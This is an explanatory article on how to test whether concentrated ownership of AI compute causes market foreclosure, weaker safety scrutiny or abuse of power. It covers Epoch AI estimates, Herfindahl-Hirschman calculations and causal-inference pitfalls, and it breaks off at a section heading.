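# Does concentrated AI compute cause harm? How to test the link to market foreclosure, weaker safety scrutiny and misuse

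## What is claimed, and what would have to be true

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers for the size of their data centres) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The data miss some chips, so the exact share may be off, but there is little doubt that a few companies own most AI compute.

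Many writers also argue that this concentration does harm because it shuts out rival companies, stops outsiders from checking whether AI models are safe, or gives a few people power they may abuse. Hardly anyone has tested these claims. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, notes that research on concentration in the wider economy leaves AI out, while research on concentration in AI looks mostly at the models and much less at the chips and data centres underneath them. To act on these claims or rebut them, people need to know what each one says and what evidence would bear on it, which depends first on who makes, sells, rents and uses the chips.

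### From chip designer to frontier developer

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that dominate AI work. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that can build the most advanced kind. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists chip design, chip manufacturing and lithography among the steps where a single provider has 80% or more of the world market.

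New entrants face high barriers at each step. A new chip factory costs more than $20 billion, according to a guide to the 2023 compute market by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. Nvidia also has an advantage in software, because most AI programmers know its CUDA system and would need time and retraining to switch to another designer's chips. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and AMD competes with Nvidia directly, but a new designer still needs a manufacturer, which for the most advanced chips has mostly meant TSMC.

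The hyperscalers buy these chips in very large numbers and install them in data centres. They use some of the capacity for their own products, and most of them rent out the rest, a business known as cloud computing. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave do the same.

The next group is the frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. Some, such as Google DeepMind, are part of a hyperscaler. OpenAI and Anthropic are not, and they rent most of their computing capacity from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. So the owner of a chip and its user are often different companies. One Epoch AI analyst guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. The analyst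 also guesses that DeepMind used slightly under half of the computing capacity Google owned.

The layers also have financial ties. The AI Now Institute describes cloud companies offering deep discounts to AI developers early on, often alongside an investment. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon took a minority stake in Anthropic worth up to $4 billion. A developer's cloud provider can therefore also be its shareholder and, if the provider sells its own models, its competitor. Most businesses that use AI are further downstream. They pay a developer for access to a finished model and never deal with a chip supplier.

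"Compute is concentrated" can refer to any of these layers, and the consequences differ by layer. If one company dominates chip design, every cloud company is exposed to the same supplier. If a few companies dominate cloud rental, developers without their own data centres are exposed to those companies.

### Three claims about harm

**Foreclosure and rushed releases.** The AI Now Institute argues that concentration gives cloud companies a reason to defend their position, both by locking customers into their systems and by "racing to release products before they're ready for widespread use". In the sharpest form of exclusion, which economists call input foreclosure, a supplier harms its rivals in another market by refusing, limiting or overpricing an input they need. A cloud company with its own AI model could do this to a developer that rents its chips. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial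 Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 specialists. One wrote anonymously that incumbents can use "compute and distribution chokepoints, exclusive supply, bundling" and other tactics to squeeze new labs, at a plausible cost to investors and creditors of between $100 million and $10 billion.

**Loss of independent scrutiny.** Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, writes that research groups without industrial-scale compute "may be unable to reproduce, scrutinise, or challenge claims about frontier systems". Cloud credits give universities tools they could not otherwise afford, but Marciniak thinks universities that accept them may drift towards topics that suit the provider's platform. The article is a narrative review, and Marciniak acknowledges that it does not try to calculate the size of any effect.

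**Concentrated power open to abuse.** The United Nations panel warns that concentration of AI capabilities in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, raised a similar concern in *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with Transformer. He said companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies, and politicians could use it against opponents to tighten their hold on power. This claim is about misuse by the people who already control the models, or by a government that can give them orders, whereas much of the debate about AI misuse concerns criminals and terrorists who get hold of a capable model.

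The best guide to how mainstream these claims are is probably the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts help to produce and more than 30 countries and international organisations advise on. Its newest edition is more guarded than any of the three claims. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which prevents independent researchers from replicating the work. They also say that competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety, and that a fault in one widely used model can spread to everything built on it. Training costs, competitive pressure and reliance on a few models all have some connection with who owns the chips, but none of them is the same as concentrated ownership.

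Bengio and colleagues' account of competition is also in tension with AI Now's. They argue that competition leads developers to rush, because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not. If that is right, a company that had shut out its rivals would have less reason to hurry, which is one way concentration could help safety. Foreclosure and rushed releases could still occur together, for instance if a few giants race one another while squeezing out smaller companies. But evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and could even count against it.

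The previous edition of the same report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), treats two kinds of concentration together. Its section on market concentration is mainly about the market for general-purpose AI models, but it also discusses compute, both as a reason few companies can enter that market and as something that is itself concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control 67% of cloud computing services, which Bengio says limits competition and innovation among smaller firms, though that figure covers cloud computing in general and not AI chips in particular. Concentration of models and concentration of compute need to be considered separately, because a company can have a large share of one without the other. For example, OpenAI can have a very large share of model users while renting nearly all its chips, and Oracle can own a great many chips without a leading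 model. The section also defines market concentration as a few companies controlling an industry, "leading to reduced competition and increased control over pricing and innovation", so adopting its definition means assuming the harm before testing for it.

### The chain from concentration to harm

For any of the three claims to hold, four things have to be true in sequence:

1. Concentration gives someone control over access to compute.
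2. That party uses the control, or the control changes somebody's incentives.
3. Conduct or access changes as a result.
4. A harm follows that would not otherwise have happened.

The table shows what each claim would need at each link.

| Link | Foreclosure | Lost scrutiny | Abuse of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control | A developer cannot get enough chips except from a company that competes with it | Outside researchers depend on a few companies for chips | A few executives or officials decide who can run the most capable systems |
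| 2. Use or incentive | The supplier refuses, delays or overcharges, or the developer fears that it will | Suppliers turn researchers away, or researchers avoid topics that might displease them | Those in control turn the systems on opponents, or people comply because they expect it |
| 3. Change | The developer trains later, trains a weaker model or gives up | Fewer outsiders test frontier models | Surveillance, manipulation or censorship increases |
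| 4. Harm | Customers pay more or get worse products | Dangerous flaws reach the public that outsiders would have caught | People lose freedoms that they would have kept under wider ownership |

Rushed releases differ slightly because they can cause harm without anyone being denied access. Incentives produce the whole effect at the second link, and the harm is any damage that more testing would have prevented.

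Any link in the argument could fail. At the first link, ownership may bring less control than it seems to, because a cloud company that has leased out its chips under a firm multi-year contract cannot easily give them to someone else. A party that owns no chips can also have control. *Artificial Intelligence* points out that when a chokepoint lies in another country, power is exercised through export licences rather than prices. The American government's limits on chip sales to China are the obvious example.

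A case from the AI Now Institute guide shows that some links in a chain can hold without resulting in harm. In 2023 AI start-ups often considered whether a cloud provider might compete with them before choosing it. Some picked Oracle, which then had about 5% of the cloud market, because it had no rival model. The possibility of being refused was enough to change the start-ups' behaviour, so the second and third links look sound. But AI Now also reports that Oracle's service was cheaper and faster than its competitors', and some of those start-ups may have ended up better off.

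Much of the literature skips the middle of the chain. The United Nations panel, for example, states in a single sentence that a small number of firms in very few countries hold access to computing and data, "creating a risk for authoritarianism". The concentration of access is evidence for the first link, but the risk of authoritarianism is a conclusion about the fourth. The panel does not say who would use the control, how, or why courts, voters and regulators would fail to stop them. It does cite other work at that point, and elsewhere it lists who "determines access" among the mechanisms that may deserve deeper study. Still, a reader could easily think the ownership figures were enough to establish the risk.

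*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that concentration alone does not establish such a route, and that an account of one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. It is equally cautious about spreading capabilities widely, because they may then be hard to monitor. Marciniak accepts that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights. He sees the greatest risk where four conditions coincide: people need the service, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. These conditions are a more useful starting point than market share because an investigator can check each one separately.

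### The vocabulary of cause and effect

Testing the later links takes four terms from the study of cause and effect.

An *outcome* is the measurable thing that is supposed to get worse. For safety scrutiny, it could be the number of outside safety evaluations that researchers publish on each new frontier model, or the number of days between the end of a model's training and its release. "Less scrutiny" is too vague on its own, and so is "authoritarianism" until someone chooses a measure of it.

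The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to that same outcome if compute had been less concentrated. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to estimate it from similar cases, and they first have to say which alternative they mean. One alternative divides the world's existing stock of chips among fifty owners. Another assumes that much of the stock would not exist without the largest owners, which is plausible because the United Nations panel reports that the five hyperscalers were making capital investments at a rate of about $650 billion a year in early 2026. A university team might find chips easier to get under the first alternative but harder under the second, so whether concentration deprives researchers of compute could depend on which alternative is used.

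A *confounder* is a factor that affects both concentration and the harm, and so can make one appear to cause the other. The cost of training is a likely confounder. Bengio and colleagues estimate that it has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Rising costs leave fewer companies able to compete at the frontier, which raises concentration. They also price university researchers out of replicating frontier models, which reduces scrutiny. Scrutiny would then fall as concentration rose even if concentration had no effect on it, and breaking up the largest owners of compute would not make training cheaper for universities.

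A *natural experiment* is an event or rule that changes some parties' access to compute for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. Suppose a flood closes a data centre that serves half of a country's university AI laboratories, while the other half keep their access. Which laboratories lose access has nothing to do with how much safety research they were doing. If the affected laboratories then publish fewer evaluations of frontier models, and the others publish as many as before, lost access is the likely reason. Even this would support only the claim that less access leads to less scrutiny. Separate evidence would be needed to show that concentrated ownership had restricted access in the first place, and that the missing evaluations would have revealed anything dangerous.

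## Measuring the concentration of compute

By September 2025 the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to Epoch AI, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site, and OpenAI uses the capacity but has no known stake in the site. A study of concentration could reasonably count these chips towards Nvidia as the maker, Oracle as the buyer or OpenAI as the user, and the results would be very different. The researcher also has to choose a unit, a boundary and a statistic, each of which can change the result again.

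### Ownership, rental and use

The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's compute. Epoch AI puts their share at 63% in the first quarter of 2024, so it rose by eight percentage points in under two years. The rise is probably more reliable than the level, because Epoch AI's newsletter shows a similar rise, from about 60% to about two-thirds, but with both figures a few points lower.

The figures for use are quite different. The table shows estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for the five American developers with the most compute. The estimates are in H100-equivalents (H100e), which express different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. The last column divides each estimate by the 16 million H100e that were probably running worldwide.

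| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

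Together the five used about 38% of the world's compute, but this estimate depends on how long chips take to go from sale to operation. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of three months, which puts 16 million in operation. With a delay of six months, only 12 million would have been running, and the five developers' 6.1 million would be 51% of that. But a longer delay would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer working chips to give their own developers, and allowing for this lowers the five's share to about 47%. So the five probably used less than half of the world's compute, though perhaps not much less.

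Much of the remaining compute seems to go to uses that rarely come up in debates about frontier AI, such as the large models that Meta and Google run to choose advertisements and posts. Some also goes to smaller developers, video generation, biology and robotics, though Epoch AI has not attempted a full breakdown.

Compute use may be growing more concentrated. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total have 40% after two and a half years. Spending in 2026 is consistent with growing concentration. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute, about three times its 2025 total, and that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity that included a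 whole data centre.

Ownership could be spreading beyond the hyperscalers. Nvidia said that other customers led its data-centre growth in the quarter ending in January 2026, and Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of Google's chips, which Epoch AI expects it to own directly. But Epoch AI's figures for shares of ownership and use are for the end of 2025. If the stock of chips triples again in 2026, as Epoch AI roughly expects, most of the chips running by the end of the year will be missing from those figures.

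The rental market, the layer between ownership and use, matters most for foreclosure and is the hardest to measure. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's compute but had no cloud business. Google said about half of its AI compute served its cloud division in 2025, but that half includes compute for the Gemini models Google sells to businesses. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that, of the roughly 5 million H100e Google owned, about 1.1 million were used in its cloud for purposes other than Gemini.

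Rental companies also rent from one another. CoreWeave owned about 850,000 H100e, but 72% of its 2025 revenue came from a single customer, which Epoch AI is almost certain was Microsoft. Microsoft rents out some of the capacity it gets from such companies. A developer that wanted to avoid Microsoft might therefore have found much less compute available at CoreWeave than CoreWeave owned. Epoch AI says it does not know whether the hyperscalers devote more compute to rental customers, their own AI developers or their other products, so any precise figure for concentration in AI rental is doubtful.

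### Who has the compute behind a rented model

It can be hard to tell even which company is using a chip. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, using its own chips. Those chips run OpenAI's models, but OpenAI cannot move them to research or another product.

Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total, and including it could raise that total by up to about 25%. Before 2026, OpenAI received only 20% of the revenue from these sales and did not pay for the chips. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received none of the revenue. Under Anthropic's arrangement with its cloud partners, Anthropic pays for the compute, records all of the revenue and then gives the partners a share. Epoch AI therefore counts that compute as Anthropic's, and estimates that it made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025.

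This follows the two companies' accounts and is reasonable for finding out who pays for compute. It is less suitable for studying control, because the developer may be unable to redirect the chips in either case. A researcher studying foreclosure should probably leave both out, and one studying how many people depend on OpenAI's models should include both.

### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI relies mostly on the sellers' financial accounts. It uses revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips each designer sold, then estimates each buyer's share.

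Estimates of each customer's share of Nvidia's sales start with the company's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts estimate the split between them. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue and Meta at 9.3%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. Epoch AI averages such figures and adjusts them to exclude Nvidia's revenue from outside data centres, which raises Microsoft's share to about 21%.

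Epoch AI then compares the result with what the buyers say they spend. The analysts' estimate of Meta's share implied that Nvidia chips took up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025. That seemed unlikely during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share from about 11% to about 13%.

Another correction allows for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers account for a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less per chip than everyone else, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, they get about 3% to 6% more chips. Finally, Epoch AI adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and its estimates of AMD and Huawei sales.

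Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI draws random values for them from plausible ranges, repeats the calculation many times and reports the middle result. It also gives a 90% range, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. For Google's own chips, this range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. Some inputs are little better than guesses. Epoch AI calls its estimate of how much of Meta's compute goes to frontier AI "pretty rough".

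Estimates of different companies' totals can also share the same error. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's sales, it has overestimated the holdings of every large Nvidia customer. Correcting that error would change these companies' shares of the world total less than it would change their counts. Epoch AI warns that when two companies' ranges overlap, their ranking is not necessarily uncertain.

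Estimates of a company's compute are uncertain even when the company discloses its power capacity. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert that into a number of chips, Epoch AI has to judge whether OpenAI meant the power drawn by its computing equipment or by whole buildings, including cooling. It gives the first reading a 90% chance. It also has to allow for rounding, the mix of older and newer Nvidia chips, and the power each type of server needs. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

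A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, which is close to the power-based estimate. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method 384,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew a little over threefold in 2025 by the spending method and more than fourfold by the power method. The world's stock tripled over the same year, so the choice of method affects whether OpenAI appears to be outgrowing the rest of the industry.

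### Chips, power or money

The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic also depends on the unit. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 74% as much power capacity as OpenAI and about 68% as much compute in H100e, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing during the year. This may be partly because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year. Anthropic also relies more on Google's and Amazon's chips, which are probably cheaper to rent. The power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, so it may not be impartial.

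H100e is usually the best of these units for comparing computing capacity, because newer chips do much more work per watt and per dollar. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's maximum. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100e. But few tasks reach a chip's maximum, and how close they get depends on the chip's memory, its software and the task itself. These differences especially affect Google's rank, because about three-quarters of its compute is in its own chips. If those chips did only half the useful work expected from their specifications, Google's share of the world total would fall from 25% to about 17%.

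Power is a useful measure when the question is about electricity supply, or when a company discloses nothing else. It needs careful interpretation because a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Spending is closer to what a rival would have to pay to compete, but it understates Google's compute because Google does not pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of computing costs Google less than half of what it costs a company that rents Nvidia chips.

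### Drawing the boundary

A worldwide total of compute is useful for studying who could train the most capable models. It is less useful for studying the access of a university that can only rent from companies operating in its own country, or the position of a government worried about depending on foreign suppliers.

National figures have large gaps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world's compute, or about 1 million H100e. This figure excludes chips smuggled into China despite American export controls, which Epoch AI separately estimates at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025. Adding them would raise China's share to between 6.5% and 13%. The figure also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Shares are assigned by the owner's nationality, so a data centre that an American company builds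 in another country counts as American.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The simplest statistic is the combined share of the largest few owners, such as the top-five share of 71%. But that share would be the same if one company owned 67% and four others owned 1% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) distinguishes that case from a more even split by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000.

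For ownership, suppose that Google has 25% of the world's compute, Meta has 10%, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have 12% each. The five contribute:

25² + 10² + (3 × 12²) = 625 + 100 + 432 = 1,157

The other 29% belongs to many smaller owners, the largest of which is probably CoreWeave, with about 4%. If so, these owners add at most about 125 points in total, which puts the HHI between about 1,160 and 1,280. This range assumes that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have equal shares, which gives the lowest possible score for their combined 36%. If Microsoft had 17%, Amazon 12% and Oracle 7%, which may be nearer the truth, the HHI would be 50 points higher.

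The squares of the shares of compute use in the table above add up to 11² + 10² + 7² + 6² + 4², or about 320 points. Nobody knows how the remaining 62% is divided. If no other user has more than 5% of the world's compute, the rest adds at most about 310 points, for a total of at most about 630.

Chip design is far more concentrated. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100e, or about 65%. Google's chips made up about 19%. If AMD, Amazon and Huawei shared the remaining 16% equally, the index would be 4,225 + 361 + 85, or about 4,670. This understates Nvidia's position for an ordinary buyer, because Google and Amazon kept their chips in their own data centres through 2025. Without those chips, Nvidia's share is above 80%, which alone contributes more than 6,400 to the index. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will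 also account for about 91% of the AI chips mentioned in research papers in 2026, although the largest developers publish little of their best work.

| Layer and boundary | HHI | Number of equal firms that would give the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design, world | about 4,670 | 2 |
| Ownership, world | 1,160–1,280 | 8 |
| Use, world | 320–630 | 16–31 |
| Use, five frontier developers only | about 2,200 | 4.5 |

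The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission classify a market as highly concentrated above 1,800 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The 2010 version set the threshold at 2,500. By either threshold, chip design is highly concentrated, while worldwide ownership and use of compute are not. The agencies revise these guidelines, so anyone relying on a threshold should check which version is in force. Merger review is also a legal test with its own rules for defining a market.

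The last row of the table uses the same estimates as the row above it, but counts only the compute of the five frontier developers. The index rises to about 2,200, which is highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines but not under the 2010 ones. Any market with only five firms scores at least 2,000, so this boundary guarantees that label under the 2023 guidelines, whatever the firms' shares. The narrow boundary might still be right if, for instance, customers see no substitute for these developers' models. But that needs separate evidence, and leaving out Chinese developers would be hard to justify.

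Squaring also magnifies errors. OpenAI's 90% range corresponds to 8–14% of the world's running compute, so its squared share contributes about 60 to 190 points.

Another weakness of the index is that it measures only one layer at a time. Google designs chips, owns more compute than anyone else, rents some of it out and trains models that compete with its customers' models. That combination gives a supplier a reason to foreclose, but it doesn't affect any of the scores in the table.

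### Does compute track capability?

Concentrated compute would be less worrying if it did not bring control of the most capable models, and a post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some reason to doubt that it does. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is about how developers could jointly slow the frontier, and it mainly discusses measures other than compute. But it also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed so much that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

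For a company of Anthropic's size, 10²⁶ operations is a small amount of computation. If chips achieve 40% of their maximum 8-bit speed, 50,000 H100s, or 0.3% of the world's running compute, could perform that many in about a month. Anthropic's entire capacity at the end of 2025 could do so in about 30 hours. At 16-bit precision, these times would roughly double, but a training run of this size would still need only a small share of the world's chips.

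The disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more, as one participant pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). According to the same discussion, the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, so Anthropic is at least not hiding a large amount of compute there.

Developers also rank differently by total compute than by capability. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's best public model scored 179.4 on Anthropic's own capability index, against 176.4 for OpenAI's. The comparison somewhat favours Anthropic, because it tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Anthropic also added a lot of compute during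 2026 and may have narrowed the compute gap.

机器之心 also reports Kaplan's view that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, and Epoch AI earlier found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. A company with 50,000 chips might be able to repeat a known training method, but it would struggle to run the many experiments needed to develop a new one.

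*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model of this process, in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under that formula, a developer with ten times as much research compute as a rival and the same staff would progress about 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, and the true relationship could be quite different. But the model captures the fact that companies find better algorithms partly by using compute, so better algorithms and concentrated compute are not really alternatives.

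Large developers may also get more from the same algorithm. Many algorithmic improvements do little or nothing in small training runs and help more as the runs grow (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A small laboratory could read about such a method and gain much less from it than Google would.

Algorithmic progress helps followers reach a fixed level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with a sixth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's current model about a year later, if it learned the same methods. The leader would have a better model by then, but if its current model is dangerous, the follower's matching model would be too.

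Compute share is therefore a better guide to who can keep advancing the frontier than to who has a dangerous model at a given moment, so it is more relevant to foreclosure than to misuse. The most useful figure for foreclosure would be how much compute each developer can devote to research, but very few companies disclose this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has started to publish some information about how it divides its compute, but comparing developers would require the same information from its rivals.

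## Why a correlation between concentration and harm proves little

Checking whether the hyperscalers' share of the world's compute correlates with a measure of harm is the simplest way to test whether concentrated compute causes that harm, but a correlation would prove little. The two will probably rise together, but almost everything to do with AI has grown since 2024, and so have many things unrelated to it.

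### A worked example with the price of gold

Epoch AI's ownership series covers the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025. Extending it backwards would not help much, because Epoch tracks Google's own chips only from 2023, and its totals are unstable until it has about a year of earlier data.

The table shows the hyperscalers' share beside the average price of gold. The shares are estimates based on an assumed steady rise from 63% to 71%. The prices come from the World Gold Council's *Gold Demand Trends Q1 2024* (2024) and *Gold Demand Trends Q3 2025* (2025), except the price for the second quarter of 2024, which is calculated from the annual average in its *Groundbreaking year for gold*.

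| Quarter | Hyperscalers' share of compute | Gold price per ounce |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 63.0% | $2,070 |
| Q2 2024 | 64.1% | $2,337 |
| Q3 2024 | 65.3% | $2,474 |
| Q4 2024 | 66.4% | $2,663 |
| Q1 2025 | 67.6% | $2,860 |
| Q2 2025 | 68.7% | $3,280 |
| Q3 2025 | 69.9% | $3,457 |
| Q4 2025 | 71.0% | $4,135 |

The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two series follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship:

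*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

Here *x* is the hyperscalers' share of compute in each quarter, *y* is the gold price, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, 67% and $2,910. A quarter raises *r* when both values are above average or both are below. Seven of the eight quarters do so, and *r* is 0.97. By a standard significance test, the odds of such a strong correlation arising by chance are less than 1 in 10,000. On the best-fitting line, gold rises by $236 an ounce for each percentage point increase in the hyperscalers' share.

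AI chips are unlikely to have caused the rise in the gold price. Electronics contain some gold, but technology companies used slightly less of it in 2025 than in 2024, according to the World Gold Council.

The significance test is wrong because it requires each quarter to be independent evidence, and these quarters are not. When two series climb steadily, each quarter mostly repeats the one before, so the eight points show little more than that both series rose.

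The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, and check whether gold rose most in the quarters when the share rose most. Gold's quarterly increases ranged from $137 to $679, but a share that rises in a straight line goes up by the same 1.1 points every quarter. Its changes therefore can't correlate with gold's, and the 0.97 came entirely from the trend. The real shares will vary around the line, but the average change is so small that errors in the estimates could easily create or hide a pattern.

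The same thing happens with series about AI. The AI Incident Database is a public record of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives its totals as 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. With only two annual totals, the correlation between incidents and anything else that rose over those years is exactly 1. Stanford HAI also reports that the proportion of businesses with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. If rising together with concentration were enough to show that concentration caused the incidents, this fall would equally show that concentration led businesses to adopt responsible-AI policies.

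The choice of starting date can reverse the correlation. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. As concentration rose, transparency fell by 18 points if measured from 2024, but rose by 3 points if measured from 2023.

A researcher should therefore expect a strong correlation between concentration and many harms whether or not concentration causes them. Suppose the chance of finding such a correlation is 95% if concentration causes harm and 90% if it doesn't. Finding one should then raise a researcher's estimate that concentration causes harm only from, say, 50% to about 51%.

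### Success brings compute

A study that compared developers instead of quarters might find that those with the most compute also had the most customers. Compute could have helped them shut out rivals, but revenue from customers also pays for compute. Epoch AI describes Anthropic securing more compute in response to fast-growing demand for its models. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, and by 2025 about half of it was serving around a billion users. SpaceX built data centres quickly, then began renting some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, which already had the demand.

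Checking whether compute or revenue rose first does not show which caused the other. Developers commit to compute well before they need it, based on forecasts, as OpenAI did with its planned spending for 2026. A developer's compute can therefore rise before its revenue even when it bought the compute because it expected that revenue.

Harmful conduct could also cause concentration. A developer that cuts its safety testing short to release a model early might win customers from more careful rivals and spend the revenue on chips. A researcher would then find that the developers with the most compute did the least testing, and might wrongly conclude that having more compute made them test less.

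### Growth behind both trends

Besides reverse causation, a confounder may explain the correlation. More capable models attract more users. Cloud companies buy more chips to serve them, and the largest can probably raise money and build data centres fastest, which increases their share of compute. More users also lead to more failures, more attempts at misuse and more journalists looking for both. Reported incidents and concentration would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

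Reported incidents rose by 55% in 2025, but the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled, so incidents per unit of compute fell by about half. The direction of the trend therefore depends on whether incidents are divided by compute. The fall is not good evidence that AI became safer, because compute is a crude measure of how much people use AI, and incident counts depend on what the English-language media cover.

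The standard response is to adjust for other factors with a regression, which fits a formula to the data and estimates a separate effect for each factor. If a researcher adjusts for capability, number of users, spending and media attention, the regression must estimate six numbers from eight quarters of data, including the effect of the hyperscalers' share and a constant term. All five factors also rose over the period, so the regression can hardly separate their effects.

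Adjusting for capability could also hide a real effect. If concentrated compute does harm by making more capable and therefore more dangerous models possible, a regression that holds capability constant excludes that harm. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that concentration was harmless.

### One world market

Economists who study supermarkets or banks can compare hundreds of towns, some with many sellers and some with few. Local markets for AI compute vary much less. A start-up in Nairobi and another in Toronto may rent from the same cloud companies, which buy many of their chips from the same designer. If the cloud companies' orders lengthen the wait for chips, they probably do so in both cities, so comparing the two would show no effect.

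Comparing developers within this market raises a different problem. When chips are scarce, one developer's gain is another's loss, so the gap between them overstates the effect of the gain. Suppose two developers would each have rented 500,000 chips, but one signs a contract early and takes 700,000, leaving 300,000 for the other. If every 100,000 chips support one research project, the first developer runs seven projects and the second runs three. The difference is four projects, but the contract gained the first developer only two, since it would otherwise have run five. Those two projects moved from one developer to the other, and the industry as a whole still runs ten.

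Anthropic's deal to rent an entire data centre from SpaceX may have left someone else short of compute. The size of that effect depends on who would otherwise have rented the capacity and how quickly they could find more, neither of which would appear in Anthropic's or SpaceX's accounts.

### Effects that come late or early

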